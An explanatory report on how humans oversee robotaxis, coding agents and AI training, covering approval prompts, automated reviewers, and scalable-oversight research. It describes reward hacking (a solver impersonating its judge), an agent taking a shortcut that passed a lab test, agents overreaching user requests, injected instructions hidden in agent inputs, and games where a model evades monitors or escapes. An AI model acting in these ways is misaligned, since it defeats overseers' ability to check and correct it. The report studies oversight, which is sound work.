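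Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It said it was now refining them "to match our current scale". This is a clear example of an oversight tool that did not carry over to a larger fleet. The cars were at Level 4 throughout, and the staff could presumably still judge a junction as well as before.

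Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

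In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions whether the cars qualify as Level 4. Smith argues that a car is at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, it is arguably at Level 3, where a human is still the fallback. Smith also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first to free them, but the software treats each car separately.

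Waymo responded by telling its cars when there is a power outage in the area, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively and ask remote staff for checks less often. This should shorten the queues for the overloaded staff. Whether it is also safe depends on how often the staff had been correcting wrong decisions, which Waymo has not disclosed.

### School buses: a fix and a wrong answer

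In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car.

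Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, a safety committee approved a correction on 30 October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. This was very fast compared with an ordinary recall, but the same ability to update every car at once had let the fault reach most of the fleet in mid-September. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November, but nobody was hit.

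The update did not end the problem. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district told Waymo that five incidents had happened after the company assured the district that updates would solve the problem, and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The query was justified, but the car was already in a safe position, so the human check made things worse. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not reject the agent's answer in this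 case.

According to the same report, four human drivers had passed the bus before the Waymo moved, and another followed the Waymo, so the agent's mistake looks less unusual. Replacing a driver with a remote agent doesn't remove human error, and this agent was judging the scene from another state.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the November 2025 update was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars, and the agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is hidden in the published filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), and a query is not a finding of fault. The update may have fixed the original error while other causes, such as the agent's wrong answer,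 remained. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*, 2026), but several of those months were school holidays.

Good averages can hide a problem like this one. Waymo answered the Austin complaints partly by citing its rate of pedestrian injuries, which is low. But passing a school bus rarely causes a crash, so crash statistics would take a long time to show that the cars were doing it. The school district noticed because its buses carry cameras. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026).

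### Tesla's gradual route

Google stopped developing a system that needed customers to pay attention, whereas Tesla sold one to millions of people, kept improving it and is now removing the driver. If Tesla succeeds, it will be evidence that a company can get from Level 2 to Level 4 by gradually improving one system.

Waymo, like Tesla, went through years of supervised driving. But its supervisors were paid test drivers, and it didn't sell the product until nobody needed to watch. Tesla relied on its customers to supervise, despite the weaknesses of that arrangement, and got experience from far more roads.

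Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 in ordinary Model Y cars, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and later ran some cars without one. The Cybercab followed on 3 September 2026. By then Tesla had adopted some of Waymo's tools. Its driverless Cybercabs operate only in Austin, and the service used to stop at 11 p.m. but now runs all night. Tesla also has remote staff, who can do more than Waymo's. The company told Markey's office that these staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

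Tesla's Cybercabs had eight reported crashes in roughly their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, in Austin, Utah, Florida and Pennsylvania. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the driverless cars were moving at no more than about 5 mph, and that in one of the incidents another vehicle ran into the back of a Cybercab. The two accounts disagree about injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that sent someone to hospital, while Webtekno reports that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

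Loynds also notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is weak evidence of how often takeovers fail, because a successful one would not appear in a crash report. The reports do show that remote drivers can cause crashes, including some with poles and dumpsters.

NHTSA is also auditing the Cybercab's safety certification. It opened the audit on the day the service began, partly because, it says, Tesla may have treated some federal standards as not applying to a car without ordinary controls. Since October it has also been reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition's evidence is three videos, and it lists no crashes.

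The agency's older investigations of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), over traffic violations and poor visibility, may matter more. When the supervised version makes a mistake, the driver may be able to correct it, but a Cybercab has no driver. Tesla may have fixed these faults in its taxi software, or its restrictions may avoid them, but it has not published evidence that would let outsiders check.

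The most important missing number is how far these taxis have driven with no one on board, because four low-speed crashes would be a good record over four million miles but a terrible one over 40,000.

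## Coding agents: asking the user to approve each action

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software by editing files and running commands, often on the user's own computer. Before it does something that could cause damage, it can show an approval prompt, which asks for the user's permission, and wait for an answer. The user therefore has unlimited time to decide and can easily refuse. A takeover request never gives a driver either of these, and a car on a motorway can't wait while its driver works out what is happening. The approval prompt fails only if the user doesn't read it or doesn't understand it.

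### How approval prompts work

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user sees the proposed command or edit and approves or rejects it. The agent can read and search files without asking, because that changes nothing.

Users can also tell the agent not to ask again about a type of command, write a rule that allows a whole class of commands, or switch off the prompts altogether. A narrow rule might allow a program that formats code, while a broad one might allow any Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, the broad rule lets the agent do almost anything.

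Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. It counts 5% who allowed any such command and another 43% whose rules were about as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval prompts switched off. Most of these users probably granted lasting permission just to get past a prompt, without deciding to let the agent act freely.

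Approval prompts suited assistants that took a few short steps. A user who asks an assistant to rename a function can tell at a glance that a request to edit the file containing it fits the task. In a long task, the eightieth command may depend on something the agent found at the sixtieth, which the user hasn't read. Most tasks were still short in early 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or the user interrupted it. But the 99.9th percentile of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August, Anthropic was promoting newer models for tasks that run for hours.

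### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's engineers reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In an August article, the company reported a figure of 97% and said users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work.

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 prompts in 100 if those 97 were for harmless commands. The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything, but people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

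Users also change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, agrees that the data don't simply show that nobody reviews anything.

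The interruptions are evidence that users are watching at least some of the time. But the interruption rate would probably rise even if users were no more watchful than before. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no, whereas a user who has switched off approvals can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn.

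The most common reason for interrupting an agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. Doing so would be hard without an approval prompt beforehand, because a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it, so an interruption often comes after the damage.

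### Whether users still read the prompts

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A language model reviewing the same commands blocked 937 of them (89%).

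The people caught six commands that the automated reviewer had let through, so adding human approval to the automated review would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results as it made the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live product might read more carefully. But the testers had far fewer prompts to review than a heavy user does in a week, and the 13.6% figure would have to improve a great deal to be acceptable.

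Some developers also report approving agents' requests without reading them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most also said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if they really do it.

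In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and distinguished reviewing an agent's code from reviewing its actions before approving them. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without a close look, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may hear about more incidents.

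These accounts are self-reported, and researchers who watched developers at work found more active supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites field observations by Huang and colleagues, who found that experienced developers rarely accepted an agent's work wholesale. They steered it and edited the results over several rounds because they thought a single attempt was unreliable. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' own interviews, however, 17 experienced developers said they rarely watched an agent while it ran, and instead planned the work with it beforehand and checked the results afterwards. These interviews date from mid-2025, most of the participants worked at Microsoft, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to watch.

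Both readings of Anthropic's data therefore seem partly right. Experienced users do check whether the agent is building what they want, but many have largely stopped checking whether each command is safe, which is what the approval prompt was for.

### The cost of reading every prompt

Suppose a developer needs 20 seconds to read a command and work out what it will do, or 2 seconds to glance at it and click approve.

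| Prompts per day | Reading each one carefully | Glancing at each one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 100 | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 400 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | 33 minutes |

The actual number of prompts varies, but Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or about four hours per working day. Carefully reading 400 prompts a day would take more than half of that time.

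If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the careful reader spends about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command they meet. That time may be well spent if the command would have wiped a company's database, but on most days the developer who glances gets the same result in less time. The danger grows with the workload, from one dangerous command in 100 working days at 10 prompts a day to one every two or three days at 400.

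### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Nobody can test a flexible agent on everything it might do, so somebody has to judge its actions as it works. That person is usually the user, who also wants to finish the job. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and a run of routine approvals encourages quick, habitual judgement. People don't easily switch back to slow reasoning when an unusual request appears. They also lose skill because they do less of the underlying work themselves, a problem Bainbridge warned about in plant operators.

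If a developer trains the agent on user approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's approvals will reward whatever is easy to approve. The agent may then learn to write confident, simplified summaries that people skim, which would weaken their checking further.

The evidence about agents themselves is thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers said they understood agent-written code only superficially. They also rely on early research into how closely developers engage with coding agents and on first-person complaints about how dull the work is. The strongest support is probably Anthropic's experiment, in which participants caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on. However, that decline was due to fatigue, which a night's sleep may reverse.

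Their evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from elsewhere. It includes an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies, an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and older research on automation, such as Bainbridge's. The endoscopists are the closest parallel, since they are experts judging something important, though an observational study can't rule out other causes. Brain connectivity while writing an essay is a poor guide to whether someone would spot a bad command. None of this work measures whether developers get worse at catching an agent's errors after a year of using one. Some probably do, but nobody knows how many or how quickly.

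Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Adaptation can also go the wrong way. Tesla drivers adapted to Autopilot's reminders by learning how long they could ignore them.
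- *Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but say that people rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a system more because it offers one. No interface fixes a job that leaves too little time for checking.
- *Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the humans giving the preferences are themselves worn down.

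A weaker version of the last objection is more convincing. Human checks can stop being worthwhile before models are perfect, once errors are so rare that people stop looking for them and another method catches more.

Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI to help preserve attention. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, which may be the most useful of their remedies. An employer could measure how many errors people miss without waiting for real ones. Anthropic did this once in its experiment, and a company could do it every week. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

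### A laboratory that tested coding agents

Approval prompts also miss errors that involve no dangerous command. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary laboratory tasks. (Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the position paper with Mitchell, so these three works aren't fully independent.) The scientists ran each agent on a set task, then examined its output and the record of what it had done.

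In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

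An approval prompt probably could not have caught this mistake. Reading a data file and computing an average are harmless commands, and a user would have been right to approve them. The mistake was in the scientific method, and only someone who knew the method and looked at the steps could have found it.

Passi and Singh propose conditions for effective oversight similar to those of Manheim and Homewood. They argue that developers have focused on letting users intervene and neglected helping them see and understand an agent's work, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At an ordinary reading speed, a user would need about half an hour to read those messages and check a one-line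 answer.

The fieldwork covers one laboratory, whose scientists were evaluating agents and so had more reason than most users to look closely. It therefore can't show how often such errors occur or how often people miss them. But it does give good reason not to blame the user. Passi and Singh want developers to let users trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it, and employers to give overseers the time and authority to act. Otherwise the user takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely, much as Uber's operator did.

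### What replaces the prompt

The simplest alternative is to restrict what the agent can do, for example by denying it access to passwords or to the live version of a product. Restrictions work even when nobody is paying attention, but someone has to choose them well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or using an automated reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through.

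A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do by confining it to a sealed-off part of the computer, where its mistakes can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Neither restrictions nor sandboxes have a published error rate comparable to the one for approval prompts.

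Claude Code's "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It lets the agent edit files within its project freely, since the user can undo those edits, and sends riskier actions to a second language model for review. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to decide. Error rates for automated reviewers have been published.

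| What Claude Code's reviewer judged | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

The 17% is the most realistic measure of missed dangers and also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo's artificial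 attacks then got past it 7% of the time, down from 12%.

Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it may be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. For everyone else, auto mode compares favourably with manual approval. Its catch rate in the testers' experiment also stayed the same however long the session was. At 400 actions a day, a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks would mean fewer than two a day.

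Data from real use are less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed between the two groups, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

How much a reviewer helps also depends on the agent. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that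 would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

The other option is to review finished work. People seem to take this more seriously than prompts, and it lets them judge a whole piece of work at once. But it is getting harder. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the rest, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Checking everything has problems too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers.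 Many tried to check every answer, at about 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Reviewing finished work also comes too late for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would take about three irreversible ones.

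## Human feedback: weaker judges supervising stronger models

A person who reviews an agent's finished work can correct that piece of work. Developers also use people's judgements to train the model, and a mistaken judgement during training can affect everything the model does afterwards.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The developer then uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, so that it can score answers nobody has read. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

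The reward model lets a limited number of human judgements guide training on far more answers, but it also copies the judges' mistakes. Suppose people compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one, and 60% of them prefer the wrong one. The reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores, and the language model learns to sound confident. Hiring more judges doesn't help, because most of them would make the same mistake.

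Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) write in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that training with human feedback works very well when people can tell good behaviour from bad. As an example of when people can't, they describe a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person couldn't reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted, or even whether it is safe to run.

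An inattentive driver only has to look up to see the hazard, but a judge of complicated code can read every line, take as long as they like, and still prefer the wrong program, so attention warnings and rest breaks don't solve the judge's problem.

Such mistakes are also harder to measure than inattention. NHTSA could work out afterwards what a driver should have seen, but if the best available judges can't tell a good answer from a bad one, nobody can count their errors. Researchers therefore study weak judges on tasks with known answers, which they hide from the judges.

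### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used a small language model in place of the human judge. The team included Leike and Sutskever, who had argued that human supervision would not scale to superintelligence. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do.

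If the large model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the small one. But it might already know how to do the task and need only a rough indication of what people wanted. Burns and colleagues measured this with the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

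Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% right when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak supervisor's answers. The model trained by the weak supervisor has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. It does better than its supervisor but still makes two and a half times as many mistakes as it would if trained on correct answers.

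The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. The results varied greatly by task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with simple training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
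| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The last task, predicting people's preferences, matters most here because reward models do the same thing. It had the worst results, and Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also improved the results on the language tasks by rewarding the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using models of intermediate size, each training the next, helped in chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none on ChatGPT preferences.

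In some cases the strong model did best partway through training and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But the researchers could find that point only by checking the model against the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model.

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why the experiment's results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, since they learn from text that people wrote. They could easily learn to give the answers their human judges expect, mistakes included, whereas the models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small language models. Second, the large models had probably seen people doing similar tasks in their training text, so even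 poor labels could bring out what they knew. This may not work for superhuman tasks, because nobody has written examples of such work for a future model to learn from.

### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

OpenAI's measure doesn't show how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. They set up games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Every model played both roles against the others, and its wins and losses gave it a separate rating for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is then:

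1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time when the two ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. To estimate how much a more capable model's rating rises in each role, the researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability |
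|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out with the other villagers which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% means the judge learned almost nothing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. The score is far higher than those for the other games, but a random player almost never wins those games.

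More capable models gained more as Guards than as Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, the better Houdinis were more likely to write a flaw that worked at all, but they didn't hide their flaws more cleverly. The exception may therefore be only weak evidence against using AI to check code from models that can already write working flaws easily.

The percentages in the table allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The following example uses the same formula and assumes that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The strongest system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer.

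| Who the game favours | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| The overseer, by 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

If the game favours neither side, every intermediate model adds another chance to fail. If it favours the overseer, two smaller steps are better than one big one, but four are too many. Engels and colleagues found the same general pattern, and in most of their games the best number of steps rose with the size of the capability gap. Oversight still generally succeeded less often as the strongest system became more capable.

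The researchers calculated the results for these chains from single games, treating each step as independent, and did not run the chains themselves. In practice, a model that had slipped past its own overseer might help the next one do the same. The games are also artificial. Another language model narrated the Wargames and decided who won, and it made a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma the target of the AI's manipulation in 12% of the transcripts. The 9.4% success rate in this game is a poor estimate of the chance of containing a real AI. The more useful result is that the value of intermediate overseers depends on which side has the advantage in checking, and this varies by task.

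### Debate and critique

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger AI systems. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument could still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

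Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate between AIs helps people judge questions about science and technology that most people know little about. The five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

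This result is encouraging but weaker than the title suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only modestly above random guessing. With roughly a hundred people per experiment, the nine-point difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. When people answered a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose by eight points, which was far from statistically significant. A group of judges with differently weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

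Debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more opportunities to be misled.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a second model (the critic) could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

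The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising a correct solution and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often with a critic involved, summarising the critic's opinion instead. With only five combinations, this is more a hypothesis than a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit, so a long exchange of arguments may be unnecessary, at least for problems like these.

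The weakest judges may do better when two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step than when they debate to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. Presumably, stronger judges can learn from a debate that would confuse weaker ones. If so, the best procedure for today's judges may not be the best one when the gap between judge and model is much larger.

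### Training a model against a critic

In these experiments, the judge evaluated models that had not been trained to win its approval. Training is a harder test because the model can try millions of answers and learn whatever the judge rewards. It may learn *reward hacking*, getting a higher score without doing the task better.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself. In one version of the training, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read a critique written by the model being trained. The model received a higher reward for its critique when the judge rejected the solution.

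| What the solver learned from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weak judge and a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the solver's performance with the weak judge alone and its performance with the correct answers. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which measures the gap from the supervisor's own performance. If the gap is measured from the judge's own 66.7%, the solver recovered about 56% of it without a critic and 76% with one.

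The critic's effect later in training matters more than the two-point improvement. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while the judge's scores for it kept rising. The solver had learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and eventually did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

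The critic also had to be restrained, because in early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The judge was biased towards long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, though the solver used its replies partly to protest in capital letters.

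Kenton and colleagues think a model trained through debate will fool the judge unless developers restrict it. Their result shows that a weak judge can stay effective for longer with the right help. But it comes from mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and they used a judge and solver from the same model family. A human supervising a superhuman AI might fail in other ways.

### AI agents as oversight researchers

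Developers could also ask AI to find better ways of supervising AI, as Leike and Sutskever had proposed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave OpenAI's weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents tried to recover as much as possible of the performance gap between two small open models at predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

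Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. On the same kind of task, Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only a tenth of the gap.

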